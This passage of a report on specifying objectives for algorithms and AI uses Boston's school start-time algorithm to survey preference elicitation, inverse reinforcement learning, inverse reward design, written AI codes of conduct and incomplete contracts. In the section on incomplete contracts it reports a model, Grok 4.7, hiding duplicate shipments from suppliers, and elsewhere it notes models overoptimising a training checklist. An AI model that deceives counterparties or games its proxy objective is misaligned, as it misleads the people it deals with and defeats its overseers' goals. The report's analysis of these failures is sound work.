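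A team from MIT won the district's competition to find a better way of planning bus routes. *Bus Routing Optimization Helps Boston Public Schools Design Better Policies* describes the team's algorithm, which assigns students to stops, combines stops into routes and assigns buses to routes. The district began using it in 2017 and cut its bus fleet by 7%. In *Optimizing Schools' Start Time and Bus Routes*, Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin (2019), who developed the method, put the saving at $5 million a year. They also used a simplified estimate of transport costs to plan start times, searching for timetables that balanced those costs against other goals.

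According to Mission Hill Gazette's *BPS will not implement new start times after blowback from parents, community* (2018), the district wanted high schools to start later because research links later starts to better health and academic results. It also wanted elementary schools to finish by 4 p.m. and promised to reinvest transport savings in the school system. The superintendent, Tommy Chang, said the existing timetable favoured white elementary students. The table uses figures from Associated Press (2017) and GBH's *Parents demand district ditch early classes for elementary students* (2017).

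| Group | Old timetable | Plan |
|---|---|---|
| Students in grades 7–12 starting at 8 a.m. or later | 27% | over 94% |
| White elementary students starting before 8 a.m. | 10% | just under half |
| Black elementary students starting before 8 a.m. | 31% | just under half |
| Latino elementary students starting before 8 a.m. | 27% | just under half |

By these measures, the plan achieved what the district wanted. But it removed the racial disparity by giving early starts to more children in all three groups, so a Black six-year-old would have been more likely to start school before 8 a.m. than under the old timetable.

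The plan would have burdened younger children and their parents most. It would have changed the times of 105 of the city's 125 schools, according to WBUR (2017). Three schools in the Jamaica Plain neighbourhood would have started at least two hours earlier, Jamaica Plain News reported. Some younger students would have finished at 1:15 p.m. Boston magazine's *Boston Public Schools Won’t Change Start Times in 2018* reports objections from the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP) and others that the change would disrupt parents' jobs and add to their childcare costs. One parent told officials at a public meeting, "Your algorithm does not value our kids," according to press reports collected by QUEST, a parents' group.

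In the letter withdrawing the plan, Chang blamed "a more significant disruption to family schedules than we intended". This suggests that the objective either left out how much each family would have to change or gave this too little weight. There is little sign that the model itself was at fault. The district kept working with the MIT team on transport, and Chang wrote in the same letter that the schedules would have improved academic outcomes.

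The process made the problem harder to notice in time. The district said it had held 17 meetings over 18 months, though parents called the outreach underwhelming. The School Committee approved the plan on Wednesday 6 December, and parents received the new start times the next night, according to WBUR's *After BPS Reschedules School Start Times By Computer, Parents Push Back* (2017). A parent may agree that teenagers need more sleep and still object to a 7:15 start for a three-year-old. Publishing a draft timetable before the vote would probably have drawn the same objections earlier.

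Bertsimas later said that when a change harms people's own children, "it is hard to see the big picture", as K-12 Dive reports. That may be true of some parents, but the big picture also includes lost jobs and childcare costs across a city. The protests were not a reliable measure of the city's values either, because Chang defended the plan to a mostly white group of parents, and white children were the least likely to start early under the old timetable. Dropping the plan kept that timetable and its early starts for most teenagers.

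### Asking people for weights

The district could have asked families how much they cared about each goal. Suppose a plan lets 10,000 teenagers start an hour later and makes 8,000 younger children start an hour earlier. If an hour counts the same for both groups, the plan gains 2,000 hours. If an hour counts one and a half times as much for a younger child, the 8,000 hours count as 12,000, and the plan loses the equivalent of 2,000.

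Families will disagree about that weight, and a vote may not settle it. Suppose the district offers three timetables, and families fall into three equal groups with these preferences.

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Late start for teenagers | Small changes | No change |
| 2 | Small changes | No change | Late start for teenagers |
| 3 | No change | Late start for teenagers | Small changes |

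Two thirds of families prefer the late start to small changes, two thirds prefer small changes to no change, and two thirds prefer no change to the late start. So whichever timetable the district picks, most families would prefer one of the others.

Averaging numerical weights avoids this circle, but it requires comparing how strongly different families feel, and it rewards people who exaggerate. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, draw on a long tradition in economics to argue that people's assessments of their own interests cannot by themselves produce a coherent measure of social welfare. Somebody also has to make a collective judgement about which values to pursue.

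People's answers can also depend on irrelevant details. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) cites an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. The order of questions can change the values people report.

Stated preferences can still improve on a cruder proxy. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked tweets by what readers said they wanted, the tweets shown were less angry but also more one-sided. In Boston, asking families to choose between complete draft timetables would probably have been more useful than asking them for abstract weights, because families could have checked each timetable against their working hours.

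### Inferring preferences from behaviour

Another approach is to work out what people want from what they do. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for an objective that would explain a person's behaviour. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe the most common assumption behind it, which is that people usually choose better options but sometimes make random mistakes. The probability of choosing an option is then proportional to

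e^(β × expected value of the option)

where β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. When β is zero, choices are completely random.

In the road-crossing example, route A takes 460 minutes and has 12 crossings, while route B takes 480 minutes and has none. Suppose the dispatcher predicts both times correctly and picks B four times out of five. If values are measured in minutes and β, which represents how rational the dispatcher is, equals 1, these choices imply that avoiding a crossing is worth about 1.8 minutes. If β is 0.1, they imply about 2.8 minutes. The system therefore has to infer how rational the dispatcher is as well as how much the dispatcher values avoiding a crossing.

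Armstrong and Mindermann prove that behaviour alone can never settle this. They describe a person as a pair, consisting of a set of preferences and a "planner" that turns preferences into actions. Two opposite pairs can produce the same choice:

- The dispatcher wants short rounds with few crossings, and picks the best route: B.
- The dispatcher wants long rounds with many crossings, and picks the worst route: B.

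Any preferences are compatible with any behaviour. The proof pairs the preferences with a planner that ignores them and does whatever the person did. Watching the dispatcher for longer does not help, because the result holds even if the system knows what the dispatcher would do in every situation.

Scientists often choose between theories that fit the data equally well by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair of preferences and planner by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Reversing both the preferences and the planner barely lengthens the program, so simplicity cannot rule out the second dispatcher. Some absurd explanations are even simpler than the realistic one. One is that people want to do exactly what they do, whereas a realistic account has to include details such as why irrelevant numbers affect what people will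 pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

The argument that realistic accounts are more complicated is informal, and the results about simplicity depend on using a reasonable programming language. Somebody could invent a language in which the true account of a person is a single symbol, but only if they already knew the true account.

A system that makes no assumptions about people's rationality can also do great harm. Whatever it does, people could have preferences for which its result falls short of the best one by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

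People nevertheless judge one another's wants and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" that they did not learn from observing behaviour. A system could also start with some of these assumptions. For example, assuming that people rarely try to get the opposite of what they want would rule out the second dispatcher.

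It is much harder to find an assumption that separates ordinary biases from unusual values. Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul counted the Shanghai couriers' tendency to choose the nearest next stop as inefficiency. That is reasonable if couriers want to finish sooner, but we cannot tell from their routes alone whether they do or whether they would accept a longer day for an easier ride.

### Treating the objective as evidence

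A written objective is also a human product, so a system can learn from it without taking it literally. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of Alice, an engineer who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. Her test maps contain only dirt, grass and targets, but the robot later encounters lava, which she never considered.

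Their method assumes that designers tend to choose objectives that work well in their tests. In this report's notation, the probability that a designer whose true values are U chooses the objective Û is proportional to

e^(β × the average U of the behaviour that Û produces in the tests)

An objective that penalises lava would have produced the same behaviour on Alice's maps as one that ignores it. The robot therefore can't learn anything about lava from her choice of objective, and should treat lava's value as unknown.

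The robot still has to decide what to do about this uncertainty. Suppose the direct path takes five steps, one of them on lava, and a detour takes nine. Each step loses the robot 1 point, and entering the lava square is equally likely to change the score by −10, 0 or +10. On average, the direct path scores −5 and the detour −9, so a robot that maximises its average score walks into the lava. If it compares the worst cases instead, the direct path scores −15 and the detour −9, so it takes the detour.

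Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this cautious approach in a simulated grid world, where lava covered 5% of the new maps. Their robot entered the lava less often than one that followed the objective literally, even when it had only raw sensor readings and no label for lava. Both robots did worse when a classifier first sorted every square into dirt, grass or target. The classifier sometimes labelled lava as a target, which misled the literal robot. The sorting also made it harder for the cautious robot to infer which objectives could explain the designer's choice and how uncertain to be about them.

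The same caution makes the robot avoid unfamiliar things that are good, such as a giant pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest having the robot ask the designer in such cases. Asking would have limits too, as Waymo found when its cars sent too many requests for help at once.

The method also depends on assumptions about the designer. The system needs information about the situations the designer had in mind. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) adds that it also needs to be told which other objectives the designer could have chosen and how the system would behave under each. The original version of the method allows for random but not systematic errors in choosing an objective.

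Systematic errors may have mattered more in Boston. If officials had tried their objective only on timetables with small changes, the method could have flagged a two-hour change as untested. But the School Committee voted unanimously for a plan that included such changes. A system that treated this vote as evidence would have inferred that two-hour changes were acceptable, making the committee's mistake part of its objective.

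### Written principles

AI developers also write principles for their models in ordinary language. Anthropic has published a "constitution" for Claude, and Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own models in September 2026. According to Digital Trends' *Microsoft’s new AI rulebook puts human control above everything else*, the draft puts absolute constraints first, such as a ban on helping with weapons capable of mass harm, then the policies of the operator (the business that deploys the model), and then the user's preferences. Models must not resist correction or shutdown, and must fail a task if completing it would break the code.

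Under a strict ranking like this, no gain for the user can justify breaking an absolute constraint. The developer therefore doesn't have to work out how much human control is worth compared with finishing every possible task, as they would with a set of weights, where a large enough gain in one goal can make up for a loss in another.

But somebody still has to interpret the words. Microsoft has asked the public how to make "human flourishing" more concrete and where its draft code is too vague to evaluate, according to ITPro's *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*. It also accepts that many of the behaviours it wants can conflict, according to InfoCom's *Η Microsoft δημοσιεύει κώδικα για ανθρώπινη εποπτεία στα μοντέλα AI* (2026). Under the draft, models should support people's autonomy but discourage emotional dependence. Those instructions may conflict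 if a lonely user wants to talk to a chatbot every evening.

Failing a task can also do harm. During the San Francisco power cut, Waymo's cars blocked streets while they waited for people to confirm what to do. One of Microsoft's scenarios tests whether a model will stop a file transfer without deciding on its own to undo the finished steps. Stopping this way keeps a person in control, but it may leave the files split between two places until the person sorts them out.

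Microsoft has not yet trained any models on the code. It plans to revise the draft after a six-week consultation and use the new version from 2027. InfoCom says its first evaluations cover 15 behaviours, each broken into features that can be scored. The published examples are artificial conversations written by one of Microsoft's models, so they are a weak guide to how a model would behave during a long task with real tools.

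OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra suggest that developers can train models to respect limits on a task. But when developers train a model against a checklist, the checklist becomes a proxy that the model can overoptimise, as Yang and colleagues found with medical questions.

Companies also disagree about the principles themselves. Anthropic's constitution describes the company as "deeply uncertain" about whether Claude could have moral status, according to The Indian Express' *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control*. Microsoft's draft says its models are not conscious and rejects the idea that they might be entitled to rights. Writing such positions down lets outsiders criticise them, but each company still decides which to adopt.

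### Incomplete contracts

Employers never write down everything they want either, yet most employees manage without a complete list. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield explain this by comparing AI objectives with contracts. A complete contract would state the reward for every action in every situation, but real contracts always leave something out. For example, an agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 may not mention what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop.

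People leave gaps in contracts because they can't foresee everything, because drafting takes time, or because a court couldn't check whether someone had met a condition. Sometimes they leave a gap deliberately and plan to renegotiate when they know more. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that optimisers' objectives have gaps for much the same reasons, so developers should expect these objectives to be wrong in places instead of treating each failure as an accident.

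Their main example is a job moving boxes across a room. A robot rewarded for each box will knock over a vase in its path if its objective doesn't mention vases. A human mover whose contract doesn't mention them either will walk round it. The mover knows that courts and social norms add implied terms to the contract, and that breaking the vase could mean paying for it, losing the job or feeling guilty.

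Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think any robust solution for AI will also need to draw on norms from outside the objective. They don't think developers can simply build in a list of those norms, because the right answer depends on the situation. Breaking a vase to save time may be fine if the boxes contain equipment for treating badly injured patients, but it may not be if those patients believe the vase is sacred. The system would need to work out what the people around it would accept, as a new employee does.

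Language models can learn many of these norms from their training text, but they don't always follow them. Grok 4.7, for example, hid duplicate shipments from its suppliers. A human trader who did this could lose the business or end up in court, whereas a model faces only the consequences its developer or operator imposes.

Another solution economists have for some incomplete contracts is to sell the business to the agent, who then bears the cost of neglecting anything that affects its value. The equivalent for AI would be a broader objective. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that a photo-tagging system could be rewarded for the network's size and advertising revenue, and penalised for bad publicity. Google's photo software once labelled Black people as gorillas, which probably hurt the company on all these measures. However, a company's success is also a proxy, and it barely reflects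 harm to people who have no influence over customers, advertisers or the press.

Parents and civil rights groups pointed out that the objective for Boston's school timetable was missing a term, and the district withdrew the timetable before any child had to follow it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse updating an objective after a system is in use, but such an update can come too late for people the system has already affected.

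### Whether preferences are the right target

Most of these methods try to learn what people prefer so that a system can satisfy those preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think this is the wrong target. They argue that people construct preferences from their values and reasons, often while making a choice, so preferences are not basic facts about a person and can change with the situation. A system that only tries to satisfy preferences has no clear target when they change or conflict.

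People may also have no overall ranking of their options. Suppose a mother can't decide between a timetable that suits her teenager and one that suits her six-year-old. If she were exactly indifferent, adding $10 to either option would make her prefer it. If it doesn't, she may think the two children's interests can't be measured on a single scale. Giving each timetable a single number would then imply a precise trade-off she has never made. Systems can instead represent her values as ranges or leave some options unranked.

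Another objection is that maximising satisfaction doesn't distinguish between acceptable preferences and unacceptable ones, such as a wish to humiliate a neighbour. Combining everyone's preferences doesn't solve this, and may give such a wish more influence if many people share it.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems should follow standards suited to their social roles, and that the people affected should negotiate and agree on those standards. A general-purpose assistant, for example, should act as a good assistant would. They accept that learning a reward from people's choices can work for narrow tasks where people are willing to measure everything they care about on one scale. A delivery firm's trade-off between fuel and overtime is probably one such task.

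In Boston, people might have agreed that no elementary school should start before 7:30 or change its start time by more than 45 minutes in a year. The algorithm could then have searched for the cheapest timetable within those limits. The limits would have ruled out the changes that angered parents most, but fewer teenagers could have started later unless the district paid for more buses. Agreeing on standards reduces the number of trade-offs but doesn't remove them, because somebody would still have had to choose 45 minutes over 30 or 60.

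An established standard can also be unfair to people with little say in it. For example, a British rule ranked children behind adults for many donated hearts, and it changed only after doctors and families objected.
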